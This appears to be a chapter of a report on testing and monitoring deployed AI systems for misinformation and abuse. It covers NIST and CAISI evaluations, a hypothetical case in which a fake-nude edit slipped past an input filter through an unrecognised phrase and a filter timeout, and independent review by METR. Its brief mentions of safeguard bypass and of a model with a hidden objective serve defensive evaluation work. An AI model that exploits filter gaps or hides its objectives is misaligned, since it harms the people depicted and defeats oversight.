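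There seems to be no newer edition. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing the 45 per cent figure in July 2026, more than a year after the assistants produced the answers. Meanwhile, the share of people who use chatbots for news rose from 7 to 10 per cent in the Reuters Institute's surveys.

### Falsehood on request

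To test for deliberate deception, testers ask the system to write articles, posts or scripts that present documented false claims as true. The grader records whether the system wrote the piece, whether it stated the claim as fact, and whether it added fake quotations or sources. A disclaimer at the top shouldn't count for much, because the user can easily delete it.

Plenty of legitimate writing contains falsehoods. The newsletter company's customers might want a satirical notice for April Fools' Day, a play about a lying mayor or a school exercise in spotting propaganda. Even an article correcting a rumour has to state it. The test needs to include all of these as harmless look-alikes.

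A system's compliance with a request for misinformation doesn't show that anyone would believe the result. To measure persuasion, researchers would have to give the text to some readers and human-written propaganda to others, then compare their beliefs. A single false article is easy to write without AI, so the system's main contribution may be volume. NPR reports that propagandists have used generative AI to increase the output of at least one pro-Kremlin site. Testing single requests doesn't measure this added volume, and limiting bulk drafting may do more good than adding another refusal rule.

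### NIST's tests

NIST's GenAI programme mostly tests whether AI-generated content can be detected, not whether content is false. Its "generators" produce synthetic content, "prompters" write the instructions, and "detectors" judge whether AI made an item, or whether it is a deepfake or carries a watermark. A perfect detector of AI text would flag a truthful press release drafted with a chatbot but would not flag a false one written by hand. NIST reported the results of a text pilot in June 2025 and scheduled new challenges on text and image watermarks for October 2026, with others on images and audio to follow. The text challenge includes a dry run on "believability", which is closer to persuasion, though believable text can be true.

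The work at CAISI (now CAISSI) deals more directly with false content. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* states that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The absolute rates were modest. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading talking points in 5 per cent of English responses and 12 per cent of Chinese ones.

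CAISI later expanded the question set and tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored each model by the average percentage of party talking points that its answers agreed with. Kimi scored about 26 per cent in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic, so an English-only test would have missed most of the problem. CAISI warns that these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones because the questions changed. Its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers another Chinese model, contain no score for agreement with party talking points, so the published results don't show a trend.

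CAISI treats this alignment score as a measure of censorship, but agreeing with talking points is different from refusing to answer. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* cites a study in which Chinese models refused 30 to 60 per cent of 145 sensitive questions, compared with 0 to 3 per cent for Western models. A model could lower its alignment score by refusing more questions. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) deals with this by grading refusal, information integrity and state-aligned framing separately. Three native Chinese speakers checked 200 responses and were told to mark polished, neutral-sounding language as state-aligned if it systematically followed the official line.

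The choice of target is open to criticism because an American agency tested only for Chinese state narratives. Its results can't show whether American models repeat American state narratives. A buyer in a third country might reasonably want both tests, though the omission doesn't make the results on Chinese narratives wrong.

### Who decides what is true

Critics of misinformation testing say that it makes the tester an arbiter of truth. If the tester chooses mostly one party's falsehoods, a system that favours the other party will look honest. Testers can also be wrong. For several months in 2021, Facebook removed posts claiming that COVID-19 was man-made, then stopped because the question was still open. If developers train models to pass such a test, one group's premature judgement can spread to millions of conversations. In the United States, critics have also accused NewsGuard of helping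 to suppress conservative media, which it denies.

Defenders answer that they mostly want to test routine facts, such as the date of an election, the maximum dose of a medicine or the streets covered by an evacuation order. A wrong answer can stop someone from voting or lead to a death. They add that refusing to check doesn't make a system neutral, since its developer has already chosen the training data and sources.

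The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove misinformation from its risk framework, but it also led to CAISI's tests for misleading Chinese narratives. On the day the plan came out, President Trump signed an order requiring language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral. So critics of misinformation testing also accept that someone can check a model's answers, but they object to who chooses the claims and how broadly misinformation is defined.

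The critics are right about live political and scientific disputes, where a false/true key may only record the tester's opinion. Their argument is weak against a wrong polling date. A tester can respect both points by tying every claim to evidence with a date on it, as in this invented extract from the newsletter company's set:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|---|
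| The council election has moved to the 14th | Electoral authority's notice, checked on the day of the test | False | Gives the correct date |
| Antibiotics cure flu | Health service guidance, checked that week | False | Explains that they don't work on viruses |
| The new bypass has made traffic worse | Two recent surveys that disagree | Unresolved | Reports the disagreement |

"Unresolved" means the same as the earlier verdict "unsettled". A chatbot fails if it confidently takes either side on the bypass. Official sources can be wrong or change, so the company keeps a copy of each one and rechecks the verdict before reusing the claim.

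For political subjects, the company includes equal numbers of false claims that favour each side and reports the results separately. If its chatbot repeats 4 of 100 claims that favour the left and 12 of 100 that favour the right, the combined rate of 8 per cent would hide the difference. Equal numbers don't guarantee equal difficulty, and real rumours may not be evenly split between the sides, so someone should read the answers before concluding from the gap that the chatbot is biased. Graders with different politics should mark the answers independently.

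Testers should publish their grading rule, as NPR did, so that a company or a critic can dispute a particular verdict. They should also publish how many claims they marked unresolved, because a tester can easily use that grade to avoid confirming a fact that somebody powerful dislikes.

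## Testing after release, keeping records and outside review

The newsletter company rechecks its list of false claims before each use because the facts may have changed. Its product also changes, sometimes without the company's knowledge, and customers find uses for it that nobody tested. Test results from before launch slowly go out of date, so the company has to keep testing.

There is little official guidance on monitoring AI systems after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. None is specifically about harmful content. A broken filter would come under functionality,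 a user seeking fake nudes under security, and a breach of the content policy under compliance. If a company gave each category to a different team, it could easily end up with no one tracking harmful content as a whole.

The document mostly lists difficulties. Workshop participants said they had no standards for monitoring and no clear plan for what to do when they found an anomaly. They also said many organisations don't track violations of their own terms of service, including the use of fine-tuned models to make CSAM. Anonymous comments can't show how common these gaps are, but Rao and colleagues also found complaints about missing standards throughout the literature.

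### Watching live use

A company that samples its traffic needs to know when a change in the figures matters. Suppose the newsletter company's filter normally flags 460 chats a week. If the flags are independent, chance alone will rarely push the count above about 525, three standard deviations (3 × √460) over the average, so the company investigates any week above that. Flags aren't always independent, because one angry customer can send a hundred flagged messages. Counting accounts instead of chats reduces these false alarms.

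The number of flags may change because of the users and not the system, as with Grok's pictures on X. It may rise before an election, for example. The company therefore also sends the same 200 prompts every night. If the answers to those prompts get worse, something in the product has changed.

Protecting privacy limits how closely anyone can examine how people use a model. Rao and colleagues cite the developers of Clio, an Anthropic monitoring tool, on the trade-off between privacy and detail. Aggregated patterns can show that many users want a certain kind of edit, but not whether a particular edit broke the policy, and Clio can't definitively establish what users intended. Removing names gives only limited protection, because times and details of activity can still identify someone. Blurring faces protects the people in a sampled image but makes it harder to judge their age.

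A reasonable compromise is for software to scan every chat while people read only the flagged ones and a small random sample. The company should tell customers about this in plain language and delete the harmless samples after grading.

User reports can't provide a violation rate. Workshop participants expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy, and according to other research, affected people may not know they can report harm. But reports can reveal harm that sampling misses. The person shown in a fake nude is often not a customer, so the reporting form has to work without an account.

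Companies could also learn from one another's failures. The OECD, the Partnership on AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology all run databases of AI incidents, but each uses its own criteria, and participants said incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. A company's own log should include incidents that the news didn't cover. In the Generative AI Profile, NIST suggests also recording near-misses (MG-4.3-002), such as a forbidden edit that only the last filter caught.

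### When to test again

Two hundred nightly prompts will detect only large changes. The table suggests a minimum for everything else.

| What changed | What to retest |
|---|---|
| The supplier's model | Everything, including over-refusal |
| The system prompt | The nightly prompts before the change goes live, then the hate and misinformation tests |
| A filter or its cut-off | Harmful requests and harmless look-alikes |
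| A tool, such as web search or a link to an image editor | Requests that use the new tool |
| The users or their language | New inputs written for them, and the grader's accuracy on the new content |
| Nothing, as far as anyone knows | The nightly prompts, and the full set every three months |

The last row is included because suppliers can change a hosted model or its filters without telling anyone. Some suppliers offer dated versions that stay fixed. These are worth choosing, although the customer must switch to another version when the supplier retires them. Testing a new cut-off for an output filter takes little work because the company can run the filter on stored outputs instead of generating new ones.

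### One violation, from report to notice

In a hypothetical case, a woman who isn't a customer fills in the company's reporting form. Someone has taken her photograph from a tennis club's newsletter, used the image editor to show her in underwear, and put the result on a page the company hosts.

Staff save the request, the filter logs and the version numbers, because restarting the system could erase them. Within an hour they take down the page, suspend the account and switch off all edits to photographs of people. If the person shown might be under 18, staff would stop and follow the company's CSAM protocol instead.

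Two faults appear in the logs. The user's request contained a phrase that the input filter didn't recognise. The output filter should have caught the picture, but it timed out. A software update nine days earlier had changed a setting so that pictures went through whenever the filter didn't respond. Retesting the supplier's model would not have found either fault.

Customers made about 30,000 edits in those nine days, and the output filter timed out on 150 of them. Two reviewers look at all 150 in greyscale and find two more violations.

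Engineers restore the setting and update the input filter to catch the new phrase and its close variants. To test the setting without using sexual images, they disconnect the output filter and send 200 harmless edits, and the editor correctly returns none of them. They then send 600 forbidden requests in varied wording, stopping each edit before a picture appears, and the input filter blocks them all. Finally, they resend the 400 legitimate images from the earlier over-refusal test. The editor blocks 26, two more than before but within the limit, and the company switches the feature back on after three days.

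The company tells the woman who complained, in plain language, what happened, what it has deleted or kept, and how to go to the police. Telling the other two people is harder. The company knows only which accounts uploaded their photographs, and the account holders may be the offenders. Searching for the victims with face recognition would intrude on them again. One victim appears with her name in a public newsletter, so the company can reach her. It doesn't find the other, and records that it didn't.

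NIST also suggests an after-action assessment (MG-4.3-001). Here, the assessment shows that nine nights of test prompts missed the fault because the filter never timed out during those tests. The company adds a nightly test with the filter disconnected.

### What a bad result can lead to

A filter change was enough in this case. If the retest had failed, the company could have limited edits of people to customers with verified identities, or withdrawn the feature. Restricting access works best when the company can tell legitimate users from others. Charging for a feature doesn't make that distinction, since offenders can pay too.

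A company can also delay a launch. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful use. He explained that the classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models, in a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model during further testing.

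The release pause is separate from Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, though news reports have confused the two. Neither decision withdrew anything already on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The quoted passage gives no error rate or pass mark for the classifiers, so an outsider can't tell how far short they fell or what would end the pause. The pause is still a useful precedent because a large developer made release depend on the quality of its classifiers.

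### A record that another person can check

Someone who took no part in a test should be able to tell from its record whether the decision was right. The table shows two invented records of the same test of the newsletter company's chatbot.

| Item | Weak record | Sound record |
|---|---|---|
| System version | "Latest chatbot" | Chatbot 4.1, supplier's model of 3 March, system prompt 17 |
| Safeguards | Not stated | All filters on; 500 requests repeated with the company's own filter off |
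| Policy | "No hate speech" | Hate policy 2.3, attached |
| Inputs | "Extensive red teaming" | 3,050 forbidden requests from the sealed set, in English, one message each |
| Exclusions | Not stated | 50 requests that got no answer because of time-outs |
| Sample size | "Thousands of prompts" | 3,000 answers, one per prompt |
| Grader errors | "Graded by AI" | Model flagged 41 answers; people read those and a random 1,500 of the rest, and found 12 violations, all among the 41 |
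| Failures | "Very few" | 12 lesser violations (0.4%), none severe; outputs stored until the next audit |
| Decision | "Approved" | Release without access to the image editor; limit for lesser violations 1% |
| Signatory | "The AI team" | Operations director, 14 April; head of support disagreed, reasons attached |

An auditor can use the sound record to check the decision by arithmetic. People read about half of the unflagged answers, so they would almost certainly have found a violation if those answers had contained five or more. Four more violations would bring the rate to about 0.5 per cent, and the upper end of its margin of error would still be below the limit. If people had read only 300 unflagged answers, as many as 28 violations could have remained and the rate might have been 1.3 per cent, so the test wouldn't have justified the release.

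The file should also include every run that the team abandoned or repeated. If a system has a 30 per cent chance of passing a test by luck, it has an 83 per cent chance of passing at least once in five runs, and a file with only the successful run would show no failures. The simplest precaution is to date the test plan and, before sending the first prompt, save it somewhere the product team can't edit it.

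### Independence, access and payment

A complete record can still be biased if everyone who worked on it wanted to launch the system. One participant in NIST's workshops asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures. Outside review is the usual answer, but its value depends on who the reviewers are, what they can see and who pays them.

Anthropic is trying an unusually deep form of outside review. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, was getting access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what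 METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Access of this kind can make a large difference. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams looked for a model's hidden objective, and the team without access to the training data failed. A reviewer who can use only the public product may find violations, but can't tell whether the developer already knew about them.

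In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a research centre that also hosts AI lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR.

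METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public despite these ties. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. Gyges's argument about authority is stronger, because METR can publish an objection but can't stop a release.

How to pay outside evaluators is the least settled matter. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from the inside, and notes that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) states that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion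 over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation, but it doesn't give Accenture's fees. Any evaluator paid by the company it assesses has a reason to keep that company happy. Most of this problem would disappear if all developers paid into a common fund and someone else chose the evaluators.

Outside reviewers need competence as well as independence and access. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, stresses reviewers' expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports open questions about both the state of the science and the field's independence. The subject of a review also matters. METR's review concerned automated research, so it offers little reassurance to a customer worried about fake nudes.

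### Assurance levels, the EU code and government tests

Companies can use the phrase "independent evaluation" for both two weeks of testing through a public interface and months of work inside the developer's offices. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference clear. The levels range from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. In September, Anthropic wrote that there were still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

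The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, is more concrete. Developers who follow it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test any model that poses "systemic risk", unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody suitable. The risks that every such developer must assess include CBRN but not hateful text or intimate images, so a developer could probably follow the code without any outsider testing its image generator for NCII.

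Governments also test some models before release. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI, now CAISI) signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to new models before and after release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) then tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that October. Each institute ran its own tests, covering biology, cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and safeguards. Their report includes the prompt for US AISI's automated safeguard grader, so others can examine how it graded the answers.

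These arrangements depend on the developers' consent, as does the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

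*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation, with testing and auditing among its five principles. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the proposal includes mandatory tests by government agencies or organisations they license, and a power to block training or deployment when safety hasn't kept up with capability. That would give reviewers the authority that Gyges finds missing. The proposal isn't bad just because Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules that would also bind its competitors.

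### Using a supplier's system card

A system card is the supplier's own report on a model's abilities, risks and tests. For a deployer like the newsletter company, it is most useful for choosing between models and for covering tests the deployer can't run, especially on CBRN content. It also helps the deployer decide what to test. For example, if the card reports weaker refusals in long conversations, the deployer should test long conversations.

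The supplier wrote the card about its own configuration, however, and many questions remain open. The deployer should ask in writing:

- Do the filters in the tests also run on the service we are buying, and can we adjust them?
- Which languages and kinds of input did the tests cover?
- Who graded the outputs, and how often were they wrong?
- How much notice will we get before the model or its filters change?
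- May we send harmful test prompts without losing our account?
- Whom do we call about a violation, and how soon will they answer?

The contract should include the answers on notice, testing and incidents. Suppliers may refuse a small customer's terms, which is a reason to prefer a supplier with a published policy on these points.

No card can cover what the deployer adds, so the newsletter company has to test its own system prompt, filters, upload feature and any link between the chatbot and the editor. It also has to check local facts, such as polling dates, and measure over-refusal on its own customers' requests, because no supplier will have tested material such as a breastfeeding charity's photographs.

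Deployers also need to send information back to the supplier. Rao and colleagues cite a finding that developers don't know how others use their models unless deployers monitor that use and share what they learn. The phrase that got past the newsletter company's input filter might also work on many other products, and only the supplier can warn all the companies that run them.

### Cost, security and confidentiality

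Monitoring is expensive, particularly when people have to read the outputs, and participants in NIST's workshops said that some organisations may avoid it for that reason. But developers can match their spending to the risk. If the newsletter company's staff spend a minute on each of the 460 chats flagged in a week, they need about eight hours. A company that can't afford that much review can offer a simpler feature.

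Each outsider with access also gives attackers another way to break in. METR reported in August 2026 that it had had two notable security incidents that year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. Reviewers can reduce the risk by working on the developer's equipment in its offices, as METR's team now does at Anthropic. Most reviews of hateful content or misinformation need only the product and the test records, so the developer doesn't need to expose its model weights.

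Anthropic argues that some safety information would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets, and Rao and colleagues note that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. These are good reasons to withhold a model's answer about weapons or a customer's chat, but not the sample size, the grader's error rates or the number of failures, none of which would help an attacker much. A reviewer can read the withheld material in confidence and publish the conclusion, provided the developer can't choose what to redact after seeing the result.

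Some companies also worry that a candid record will be used against them in court, and it might be. But they may need the record for their own defence, as under the British law on generators of fake nudes, and a record that contains only successes may not convince a judge.
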